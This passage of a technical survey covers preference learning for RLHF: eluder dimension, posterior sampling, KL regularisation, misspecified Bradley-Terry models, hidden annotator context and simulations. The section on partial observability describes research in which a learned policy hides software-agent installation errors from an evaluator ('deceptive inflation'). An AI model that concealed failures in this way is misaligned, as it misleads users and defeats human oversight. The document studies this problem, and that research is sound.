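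The eluder dimension measures how long new comparisons can remain surprising. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, define it for differences in utility. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of models on human judgements.) For a utility function $R$, let $\Delta_i R$ be the difference it assigns to the options in comparison $i$. The uncertainty about comparison $t$ is

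$$U_t = \sup_{R_1,R_2}\frac{|\Delta_t R_1 - \Delta_t R_2|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{i<t}(\Delta_i R_1 - \Delta_i R_2)^2}} .$$

$U_t$ is large if two functions in the class nearly agree on all past comparisons but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest total of $\min\{1, U_t^2\}$ over all sequences of $T$ comparisons. With linear utilities, $U_t^2$ is at most about $x_t^\top M_{t-1}^{-1}x_t$, and the total is at most a multiple of $d\log T$.

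The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose one of 1,000 texts has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. There are only 1,000 possible utility functions, so the logarithm of the class size is 6.9. But the eluder dimension is about 1,000 for a small enough $\lambda$, because finding that 600 texts have utility 0 does not reveal which of the other 400 has utility 1.

Neither measure can replace a minimum eigenvalue. The eluder dimension limits how often the learner can badly mispredict the comparisons it makes, but it does not ensure that those comparisons reveal every utility.

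### Posterior sampling with general functions

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply posterior sampling to trajectories of $H$ steps. Their learner keeps a posterior over action-value functions, which give the total utility still to come after each action in each state. In each round it draws one such function, computes the best policy under it, and compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. The learner therefore needs only one new draw per round, while Dueling Posterior Sampling needs two.

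They bound the regret after $T$ rounds by a multiple of

$$H\sqrt{d\,T\,\beta}, \qquad \beta = 98\,\kappa^2\log\frac{2HN}{\delta}.$$

Here $N$ is a bracketing number and $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, which counts surprises in how far the value of one step differs from the reward plus the value of the next step. The constant $\kappa$ is the inverse of the link function's smallest slope over differences from $-H$ to $H$. For the logistic link, it equals $2 + e^H + e^{-H}$, which is about 150 for $H = 5$ and 22,000 for $H = 10$.

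The proof relies on a lemma that shows what the learner finds out about utilities. Let $g$ and $g'$ be two draws from the posterior, applied to the comparison $x_t$ in round $t$. With high probability, the expected squared disagreements satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb E\left[(g(x_t)-g'(x_t))^2\right] \le 4\gamma_T,$$

where $\gamma_T$ has almost the same form as $\beta$ and typically grows like $\log T$. In the Bayesian setting, the truth has the same distribution as a draw given the data, so draws are also close to the truth on average. But the sum covers only the comparisons the learner makes. Two draws may agree on all of these and still assign very different utilities to an option that the learner has stopped trying.

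The constants are also large. With gaps of up to 5, the lemma guarantees an average squared disagreement below 1 only after tens of millions of comparisons.

The regret bound is also limited because it averages over true utilities drawn from the prior and requires a larger class of functions that contains every posterior the learner might form. For a finite class, Feng and Fu can bound the logarithm of the size of this larger class only by $T\log 2$, since $T$ binary answers can produce $2^T$ different datasets. The regret bound then grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing. Their argument also treats the posterior as essentially a maximum-likelihood estimate. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem justifies this for large samples and a fixed number of parameters, but not for general functions.

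#### A bonus for optimistic utilities

Ordinary posterior sampling can explore too little when one asks for a guarantee that holds for every truth instead of an average over the prior. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, change the distribution from which the learner draws. They multiply the posterior by

$$\exp\left(\mu\sum_{i<t}\max_a\left[u(a) - u(b_i)\right]\right),$$

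where $b_i$ is the option that the other draw selected in round $i$ and $\mu$ sets the strength of the bonus. Utilities under which some option would have been much better than $b_i$ thus become more probable. For linear utilities with $d$ features, they prove expected regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that order in the worst case.

A rough calculation for two options shows how the bonus affects recovery. Suppose the better option leads by 0.2 and both draws usually select it. Each such round adds a bonus for utilities that put the other option first. Each informative comparison counts against those utilities, by about 0.05 times the reversed gap when that gap is small. Offsetting the bonus after a million rounds with $\mu = 0.001$ therefore takes about 20,000 informative comparisons, compared with about 100 for the ordinary posterior in the earlier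 linear example. The extra comparisons make the draws that rank the options correctly much more accurate, though the theorem guarantees only low regret.

### Why KL regularisation makes greedy choices safe

The KL penalty removes much of the need for deliberate exploration. The result of Wu and colleagues uses no posterior draws and no bonus. In each round the learner samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a preference and refits the utilities by maximum likelihood. It then adopts the policy that is optimal under the new estimate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the regret is at most of order

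$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension, $N$ is the number of candidate utility functions and $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength $\beta$ used in direct preference optimization.

This is because an optimal policy under a KL penalty has the form $\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta R(a)}$. If $R$ lies between 0 and 1, a response's probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of $e^\eta$ relative to the reference policy. This limits the failure that Zhu and colleagues found, in which a learner relies entirely on a barely tested option.

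This regret differs from the one in the previous section. It measures the shortfall against the best regularised policy, which is itself random, and it counts only the response from the learner's policy. The response from the reference policy provides information without adding to the regret.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound only on regret, but their sampling rule also recovers the utilities when there are few options. Suppose the reference policy serves coffee, tea and juice with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\eta = 1$. Whatever the estimates are, at least 3.68% of rounds compare coffee with juice. Every other pair of drinks also keeps appearing at a steady rate, so the minimum eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The same holds if the learner uses posterior draws instead of the estimate, since the limit of $e^{\pm\eta}$ applies to any utilities between 0 and 1.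 If the logistic model is correct, the draws converge to the true utility differences, with errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

Weak regularisation makes this protection much less useful. A penalty strength of 0.1 means $\eta = 10$, which makes the factor $e^\eta$ about 22,000. Language models also have so many possible responses that most never appear in the data. The utilities of these missing responses can be recovered only through features they share with responses people have compared.

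## What the draws converge to when the preference model is wrong

The convergence proofs assume that some utilities in the fitted model reproduce people's actual choice probabilities. If none do, the posterior still narrows as comparisons accumulate, but around the utilities that best fit the data. The draws can converge to the wrong values even as the minimum eigenvalue grows without limit and their variance shrinks to zero.

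### The closest utilities

Suppose people choose option $i$ over option $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, and a share $w_{ij}$ of all comparisons involves that pair. A Bradley-Terry model with utilities $u$ predicts the probability $q_{ij} = \sigma(u_i - u_j)$ instead. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data, per comparison, is

$$D(u) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right].$$

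The divergence $D(u)$ is zero if every prediction is right and positive otherwise. Let $u^*$ be the utilities that minimise it. After $n$ comparisons, the likelihood of any other utilities $u$ is lower than that of $u^*$ by a factor of roughly $e^{n(D(u)-D(u^*))}$. This factor eventually outweighs any prior that gives positive density to the region around $u^*$.

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior ends up inside a set he called the "asymptotic carrier", which may contain several points. The posterior need not converge within that set. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1, while the person actually chooses each option half the time. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds that A is better by $e$, so the log odds are A's wins minus B's wins. After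 10,000 answers, this difference is typically around 100 in either direction. The learner is then almost certain of one possibility, but it will keep switching between the two forever.

A logistic model with a separate utility for each option avoids this problem because $D$ has only one minimum, apart from the free constant. The minimum is finite when the answers eventually meet Ford's condition. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions for convergence to a single point and found that exponential models, which include the logistic one, behave well under mild assumptions.

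*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the Bernstein-von Mises theorem to wrong models. If the minimiser $u^*$ is unique and the model is smooth, the posterior still becomes normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which converges to $u^*$. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is log-concave. A logistic preference model with linear utilities and a Gaussian prior meets both concavity conditions.

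For more flexible models, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the closest points in the prior's support. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement, that the prior put some weight near the closest distribution, does not guarantee this.

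### Different comparisons, different limits

Setting the derivative of $D$ to zero gives one equation for each option $i$:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(u_i^* - u_j^*) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The fitted utilities therefore match each option's overall win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each opponent. The limit depends on how often people compare each pair, because that affects the overall win rates.

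The person from the café, whose choices follow the linear link, picks coffee over tea 60% of the time, tea over juice 80%, and coffee over juice 90%. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model converges to on different sets of comparisons.

| Pairs compared equally often | Coffee minus tea | Tea minus juice | Coffee minus juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee–tea, tea–juice | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Coffee–tea, coffee–juice | 0.41 | 1.79 | 2.20 |
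| Tea–juice, coffee–juice | 0.81 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| All three pairs | 0.49 | 1.51 | 2.00 |

In the first three rows, the model fits its data perfectly, so no test on those data could reveal that the link is wrong. The misfit appears only when the comparisons form a loop. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the comparison data and examines when a Bradley-Terry model can represent them. For a finite set of options, the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop, and the café customer's do not.

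The order of the drinks is the same in every row. With a mixed population, even the order can depend on the comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) constructs this population of three types, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model:

| Option | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.53 |
| B | 2.30 | 0 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
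| C | 0 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.07 |

Overall, A beats B 63.9% of the time, B beats C 63.9% and C beats A 54.9%. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted utilities are 0.12 for A, 0 for B and −0.12 for C. If we add an exact duplicate of C and people compare all six pairs equally often, B's fitted utility becomes 0.10 higher than A's, although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because the duplicate doubles the number of comparisons with C, which loses to B more often than not but beats A more often than not.

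### A divided population

Suppose A beats B by 2 units for 60% of people, and B beats A by 4 units for the other 40%. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, and each comparison comes from a new person picked at random. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) = 0.6\times 0.881 + 0.4\times 0.018 = 0.536 .$$

The fitted gap is therefore $\log(0.536/0.464) = 0.14$ in favour of A. But the mean gap is $0.6\times2 - 0.4\times4 = -0.4$, which favours B. The minority's preference is twice as strong, but minority members choose their preferred option only 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the majority, and this difference is too small to offset the majority's larger size.

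After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior for the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and nearly every draw ranks A first. The mean gap of −0.4 is 27 standard deviations from the fitted gap, and its likelihood is lower by a factor of about $10^{159}$.

Strictly speaking, the Bradley-Terry model is not misspecified here, since it reproduces the only choice probability. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.14 would produce the same data. The mistake is to interpret the fitted gap as an average of people's utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) similarly notes that many Bradley-Terry comparisons based on one set of utilities recover it up to a constant, but that this is not guaranteed when each answer comes from a mixture of users.

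The claim that B is better on average, with a mean of −0.4, also assumes that one unit of utility is worth the same to everyone. Choices can't confirm this, because they reveal each person's utilities only in units of that person's own noise. If a unit were worth over a third more to the majority than to the minority, A would be better on average, but the choice data would be the same. The mean also gives each person equal weight.

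#### A posterior of the wrong width

Now suppose the 10,000 answers come from 100 people who each answer 100 times, and the learner still treats them as independent answers from one person. The posterior's standard deviation is still about 0.02. But the fitted gap now depends mostly on how many of the 100 people belong to the majority, and its actual standard deviation across samples is about 0.17. B comes out ahead in about 20% of samples, and the posterior probability that B is better is usually near 1 in those samples.

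Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem explains the discrepancy. Let $V$ be the curvature of the divergence at its minimum and $S$ the actual covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient, both per independent observation (here, one person's 100 answers). With $n$ observations, the posterior covariance is approximately $V^{-1}/n$, while the covariance of the estimate across datasets is approximately the "sandwich" $V^{-1}SV^{-1}/n$. The two agree when the model is correct, because then $S = V$. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a normal distribution with variance 1 to data whose variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior interval for the mean is too narrow if $\sigma^2$ is above 1 and too wide if it is below. A learner can correct the width by using the sandwich covariance, but its draws still converge to the same value.

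### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who gave the answer or which instructions they followed. In one of its examples, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This harms low-income students far more than the small time saving benefits the majority.

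They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted utilities rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate. This follows because the equations for $u^*$ require each option's fitted win rate to match its actual one, and an option's fitted win rate rises with its fitted utility.

Their synthetic experiment shows how far this ranking can be from the ranking by mean utility. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Its utility is always $a$ if $a$ is below 0.8, and otherwise is $2a$ or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden coin flip that applies to both options in a comparison. Every option therefore has mean utility $a$, but the option at 0.9 beats a randomly chosen option only 50% of the time, while the option at 0.7 wins 80% of the time. The fitted model ranks the options at 0.9 and 0.4 equally.

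The fitted ranking still matches the ranking by mean utility if each option's deviation from its mean is independent of the others' and has the same distribution, provided that small differences between the deviations are possible. This is because the difference between two such deviations is symmetric around zero. The divided population lacks this symmetry, since the gap between A and B is 2.4 above its mean for 60% of people and 3.6 below it for the rest. Even when the ranking is correct, the size of the fitted gap may be wrong. Suppose A's mean utility is 1 higher than B's, and each person's taste adds or subtracts 1 from each option independently. The fitted gap is then 0.71.

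#### Learning a distribution for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that assigns each option a distribution of utilities instead of a single value. In one version the distributions are Gaussian, and A beats B with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

A large spread $\sigma_A$ suggests that hidden context affects option A. This spread is separate from posterior uncertainty and need not shrink as data accumulate.

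They tested the idea on Anthropic's conversations, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The Gaussian version attributed 89% of the variation in utility to visible features when trained on the helpfulness data and 77% when trained on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when trained on both. They also scored responses by the 1st percentile of the learned utility distribution, which penalises responses that divide the annotators. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of tests with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Using the 1st percentile score with a version that spreads probability over fixed utility levels reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

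This makes the method useful for finding disputed responses, but it cannot recover mean utilities in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover them from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons do not determine means and spreads, and this proof applies directly to the Gaussian version.

Recording who gave each answer helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. If each person in the divided population compares A with B twice, 86% give the same answer both times. If everyone preferred A by 0.14, only 50% would. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. But repeated comparisons can also reveal types, as in this example,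 if the learner can link them to the same person. The learner could then keep a separate posterior for each person or type, though it would still have to decide how to weigh one person's units of utility against another's.

### Choices that reflect regret

People who compare two clips of a robot's behaviour may judge its decisions instead of adding up the rewards in each clip. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its charger. One clip shows two steps towards the charger and the other shows two steps away. Each clip's rewards sum to −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

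*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare regret, meaning how much worse the robot's decisions were than optimal ones. For a clip $\tau$, this is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable total reward from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Each step away from the charger has a regret of 2, one for the step and one for the step back. The second clip thus has a regret of 4 and the first has none. Under a logistic link the person prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

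A learner that assumes preferences depend on summed reward will converge to a reward of 0 for each step towards the charger and −2 for each step away, up to a constant, although both true rewards are −1. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that, in general, the fitted function is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the negative of the regret of one action.

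The mistake does not harm behaviour if the highest fitted reward in every state is exactly 0, because the best policy is then to take the action with the highest fitted reward at each step. But comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to every reward. If the learner adds 3 to both fitted rewards, the robot earns 3 for a step forwards and 1 for a step back, so it can keep earning reward by pacing up and down forever and never reach the charger. Knox and colleagues recommend treating the fitted function as an advantage and taking the action with the highest value, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action that is.

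This remedy recovers good behaviour but not the true rewards, which matters if the environment changes. Suppose someone installs a second charger one step behind the robot, while the old one is five steps ahead. Going back is now better under the true rewards, but the learned advantage is still higher for going forwards.

The learner can use regret in the likelihood to recover rewards that transfer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited regret-based choices between all clips of a given length determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof holds even for noiseless choices and does not require a known discount factor. But $V^*$ is nonlinear in the rewards, so the learner must solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function, and the results based on a fixed design matrix no longer apply. The model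 also assumes that people recognise optimal decisions.

Regret and summed reward predict the same choices when transitions are deterministic and people compare complete episodes from the same starting state. A learner that shows people such episodes avoids the problem. Dueling Posterior Sampling does this when its environment meets these conditions.

### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

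Suppose a software agent can try to install a package, with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 4 to the user, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6 and no attempt 0. The evaluator sees only a log, which is empty both when the agent hides a failure and when it makes no attempt. When the log is empty, the evaluator assumes a 10% chance of a hidden failure and so values the log at $0.1\times(-6) + 0.9\times 0 = -0.6$.

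| Policy | True expected utility | Expected utility learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Install, with errors visible | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Install, with errors hidden | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.6 |

A logistic model reproduces all of this evaluator's choice probabilities, so more comparisons would only make the learner more certain that hiding errors is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves more generally that if each behaviour always produces the same observation, the learner converges to the utility that the evaluator expects on seeing that observation.

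The paper distinguishes two ways the resulting policy can be worse than a truly optimal one. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better to the evaluator and leads them to overestimate its utility more. In "overjustification", the policy lowers true utility in order to reduce the evaluator's underestimation, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. At least one of these must occur if the resulting policy doesn't maximize true utility and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximize utility as the evaluator perceives it.

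The remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the preference model. The features of an empty log then become a weighted average of 10% hidden failure and 90% no attempt. This corrects the likelihood but can leave some directions unidentifiable. For example, raising the utility of a hidden failure by 9 and lowering that of no attempt by 1 leaves the value of an empty log at −0.6, so the change cannot be detected by comparing logs. A hidden failure could therefore be worth 3, in which case hiding errors would be best. But the problem is now visible in the design matrix, whose minimum eigenvalue over all differences in utility stays at the ridge term.

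Such ambiguity can disappear if a trajectory's utility has to be the sum of rewards for its individual states, because this rules out some combinations of changes. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the utilities. In four simulated settings with exact choice probabilities, the standard method never found the optimal policy, while the method that modelled beliefs found it in three. The paper attributes one of those successes to luck, since some ambiguity remained in that setting.

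### Unreliable workers

People who share the same utilities can still differ in how carefully they answer. In Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, worker $s$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(\beta_s(r_i-r_j)\right), \qquad -1\le\beta_s\le1 .$$

A reliable worker has $\beta_s = 1$, someone who clicks at random has $\beta_s = 0$, and an adversary who reverses every preference has $\beta_s = -1$.

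Suppose 50% of answers come from reliable workers, 30% from random clickers and 20% from adversaries. If A's true utility is 2 higher than B's, A wins 61% of comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.47. If the true gap is 4, the fitted gap is only 0.60. Random clickers shrink the gaps, but a pair's order reverses only if more answers come from adversaries than from reliable workers.

Estimating each worker's $\beta_s$ along with the utilities removes this distortion, but it recovers the utilities only up to scale and sign. Reversing the sign of every utility and every $\beta_s$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. With a symmetric prior, the posterior therefore has two mirror-image peaks, and the draws keep switching between them, as in Berk's case with more than one closest point. Prior information about the workers can settle the sign. If the prior gives each worker 9 to 1 odds of having a positive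 $\beta_s$, and the data split ten workers into groups of eight and two, the odds are $9^6$, or about 530,000 to 1, that the eight are the reliable ones.

Shejole and colleagues estimate the parameters by alternating between updates for the workers and the items. For each answer, they add a random variable that makes the logistic likelihood Gaussian, so each update has an exact solution. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point of the likelihood, which may not be the true utilities. One of their theorems bounds rewards at 0.1 in absolute value, so even a reliable worker would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. The theorem also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of workers times the number of items. That product is 37 million for their dataset of age comparisons between faces, which contains about 250,000 comparisons.

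The method ordered 79.2% of face pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the ordinary model deteriorated substantially, while the models of worker reliability deteriorated much less. These tests measured the order of the items, not the size of the utility gaps.

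A model of worker reliability can also misclassify people with different tastes as adversaries. If A and B are the only options, it would fit the divided population as one group of honest workers and one group of adversaries. Adding options helps to separate the two explanations, because an adversary reverses every preference, while a person with different tastes usually agrees with the majority on some pairs.

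### When the best option survives

A model with the wrong link can still rank the options correctly. Suppose choices depend on a single set of utilities through some strictly increasing, symmetric link, the fitted model gives each option its own utility, and people compare all pairs equally often. An option's average win rate then rises with its true utility. The fitted utilities follow the same order as the win rates, so they also match the order of the true utilities.

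The ranking can be wrong if the pairs are not compared equally often. Suppose the café customer, who follows the linear link, now has utilities of 0.41 for coffee, 0.40 for cocoa, 0.20 for tea and 0 for juice, and compares only coffee with tea, tea with juice and cocoa with juice. The customer chooses the first drink in each pair 71%, 70% and 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then puts coffee 1.74 above juice (0.90 + 0.85, before rounding) and cocoa 2.20 above juice, so it wrongly ranks cocoa first. Even a correct ranking may not be enough to identify the best choice when outcomes are uncertain, as with the vending machine.

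Posterior sampling does not compare all pairs equally often, but a learner that makes two independent draws per round from an exact logistic posterior can settle only on an option that no other option beats more than half the time. Suppose it settles on option $k$, so that the probability of a draw selecting $k$ tends to one. Both draws rarely miss $k$ at once, so nearly all informative comparisons are between $k$ and one other option. For each rival $j$, the fitted utility gap between $k$ and $j$ tends to the log-odds of $k$ beating $j$. If $j$ won more than half of these comparisons, the draws would come to favour $j$, and the learner would not settle on $k$.

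If a single set of utilities explains the choices, the option the learner settles on is the true best, even if the model uses the wrong link function. In the divided population, the learner settles on A, although B has the higher mean utility. The result can also differ from that of a model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The fitted model ranks B first, because B's average win rate is 74% and A's is 51%, but a learner that chooses its own comparisons can settle only on A.

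The argument does not guarantee that the learner will settle. In the population of three types, every option loses to some other option more than half the time, so the learner can never settle on one. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies this problem for Bayesian learners in general, whose actions sometimes never converge when their model is wrong.

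## Simulations with known utilities

In a simulation, researchers choose the utilities and generate the answers from them, so they could measure the error of every posterior draw, which is impossible with a real person. Most published experiments measure something else, usually how much reward the learner earns or how well it predicts new answers.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling in three environments

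Novoseller and colleagues tested their algorithm in three simulated environments and ran each method 100 times. The first, RiverSwim, has six states and two actions. Always taking one action gives the best chance of reaching a valuable goal, while the other action leads to a small reward that the learner finds quickly. The second has 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transitions and rewards. In the third, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its position and velocity are each divided into ten intervals, which gives 100 states, and there are three actions. The learner has to estimate one utility for each combination of state and action, so the three environments have 12, 50 and 300 utilities.

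The simulated person compares the total rewards of two trajectories. Novoseller and colleagues generated these choices with a logistic link at four temperatures, from 0.001 (almost noiseless) to 10, or to 100 in Mountain Car. They also used a linear link, scaled to keep every probability between 0 and 1. This scaling made its choices the noisiest of all. In a 50-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the simulated person prefers a trajectory whose total reward is 5 higher only 55% of the time under this link.

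The simulations tested three posteriors over the rewards. The first, Bayesian linear regression, is the only one covered by the convergence proof. The second, the Gaussian process preference model, combines a Gaussian prior with a logistic likelihood and samples from a Laplace approximation. The third, Gaussian process regression, labels the winning trajectory +½ and the losing one −½, and treats each label as a noisy measurement of that trajectory's total reward.

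Gaussian process regression can fail to recover utilities even from unlimited data. Suppose the café customer compares coffee with tea and tea with juice equally often. Coffee's average label is 0.1. Tea's is also 0.1, because its wins over juice outweigh its losses to coffee. The posterior would converge to equal utilities for coffee and tea, although coffee's true utility is 0.1 higher.

In the simulations, all three versions earned much more reward than EPMC, an earlier preference-based method that explores by taking random actions. They came close to PSRL, a posterior sampling method that receives the numerical reward at every step and so indicates the best a preference learner could do. The choice of posterior made little difference, though the Gaussian process versions often did best.

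These results measure reward earned, and earning high reward requires only the weakest form of recovery. In Mountain Car, for example, every step gives a reward of −1, so all 300 true utilities are the same. The learner mainly has to discover that steps have negative utility. It can infer this constant by comparing episodes of different lengths, which occur because an episode ends when the car reaches the goal.

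Novoseller and colleagues also tuned for reward rather than accurate uncertainty. They multiplied the Laplace approximation's covariance by an adjustable factor, and the best value was 0.01 in both the random environments and Mountain Car. At that value, the standard deviation of a draw is a tenth of what the approximation implies.

### Why the least noisy preferences were not always the easiest

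In RiverSwim, most versions performed best at temperature 1, the second-lowest noise level. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noiseless preferences make it harder for the learner to escape the policy that collects the small reward. They tuned only on the least noisy preferences, so tuning doesn't account for the result.

A small example with three trajectories, whose total rewards are 0, 0.1 and 5, suggests how this happens. At temperature 0.001, the trajectory with the higher total always wins, even when the margin is only 0.1. A linear regression on equal numbers of each of the three pairwise comparisons then spaces the trajectories evenly, so the reward of 0.1 seems worth half as much as the reward of 5. The learner will therefore settle for the smaller reward unless it expects to get the larger one more than half the time.

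At temperature 1, the person chooses the small reward over no reward only 52% of the time, but chooses the goal over either alternative 99% of the time. The regression now estimates the small reward's utility at 3% of the goal's, close to the true 2%. As in the earlier comparison of noisy and noiseless choices, the person's errors provide information about how much the utilities differ.

### Comparing learned and true weights

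Robotics researchers have measured recovery more directly. Their algorithms usually choose comparisons to estimate a person's weights, not to earn reward during learning. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2017, for learning how people want a car to drive.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) draws a random vector of true weights $r$, simulates a person with those weights, and scores the learner by

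$$m = \frac{r^\top \hat r}{\|r\|\,\|\hat r\|},$$

where $\hat r$ is the posterior mean. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, often called "alignment", and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Later papers kept the measure and similar small tasks. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses it on seven tasks, including a driving task with four features and a lunar lander task with six.

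*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) compared three ways of choosing trajectories for 100 simulated users to rank. With each method, each user ranked 30 sets of four trajectories. The methods ended with similar cosines except when there were many features. The paper's summary score is the area under the curve of cosine against number of rankings, which rewards fast learning, so a method can score well without converging.

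The cosine can also conflict with the other senses of recovery. The table shows the cosine for the café customer, whose true utilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The third column shows it after subtracting the mean from each set of utilities, which removes the free constant.

| Learned utilities (coffee, tea, juice) | Cosine | Cosine without the constant | Drink chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4, 5.3, 5.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | coffee |
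| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | coffee |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.42 | coffee |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.88 | tea |

The only learner that chooses the wrong drink has the highest raw cosine, above that of a learner that gets every difference right. Removing the constant corrects the first row, but the learner with a cosine of 0.42 still makes better choices than the one with 0.88.

The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so it does not measure how strong the learned preferences are. It also describes the centre of the posterior, not the individual draws. Suppose the true weight vector has four entries and length 1, and the posterior has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 in each entry. The cosine is then 1 for the mean but about 0.8 for a typical draw.

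Other measures assess the behaviour that the learned weights produce. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) finds the best path under the learned weights and computes its cost under the true ones. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that imperfect weights can score perfectly on a measure of this kind, but that the measure is not global, since weights that produce the best path in one task may fail in another. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the designer specify what counts as similar to the true reward and chooses comparisons to learn a reward that is similar in that sense.

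#### Held-out likelihood

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports both the cosine and the log-likelihood of answers the learner wasn't trained on. The log-likelihood doesn't require the true weights, so it also works with real people.

Log-likelihood on test answers can be insensitive to errors in the utilities. For example, no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the café customer's choices. When each comparison appears equally often, the true probabilities give an average log-likelihood of −0.4995, and the closest Bradley-Terry model gives −0.5008. This gap would reach two standard errors only with about 6,000 test answers.

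### A Kalman filter for neural reward models

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use held-out likelihood to test a posterior over neural networks. Their reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units, so it has more than 4,000 parameters, and a full covariance matrix would have more than 16 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the parameters $\theta$ to a 200-dimensional subspace:

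$$\theta = Az + \theta_* .$$

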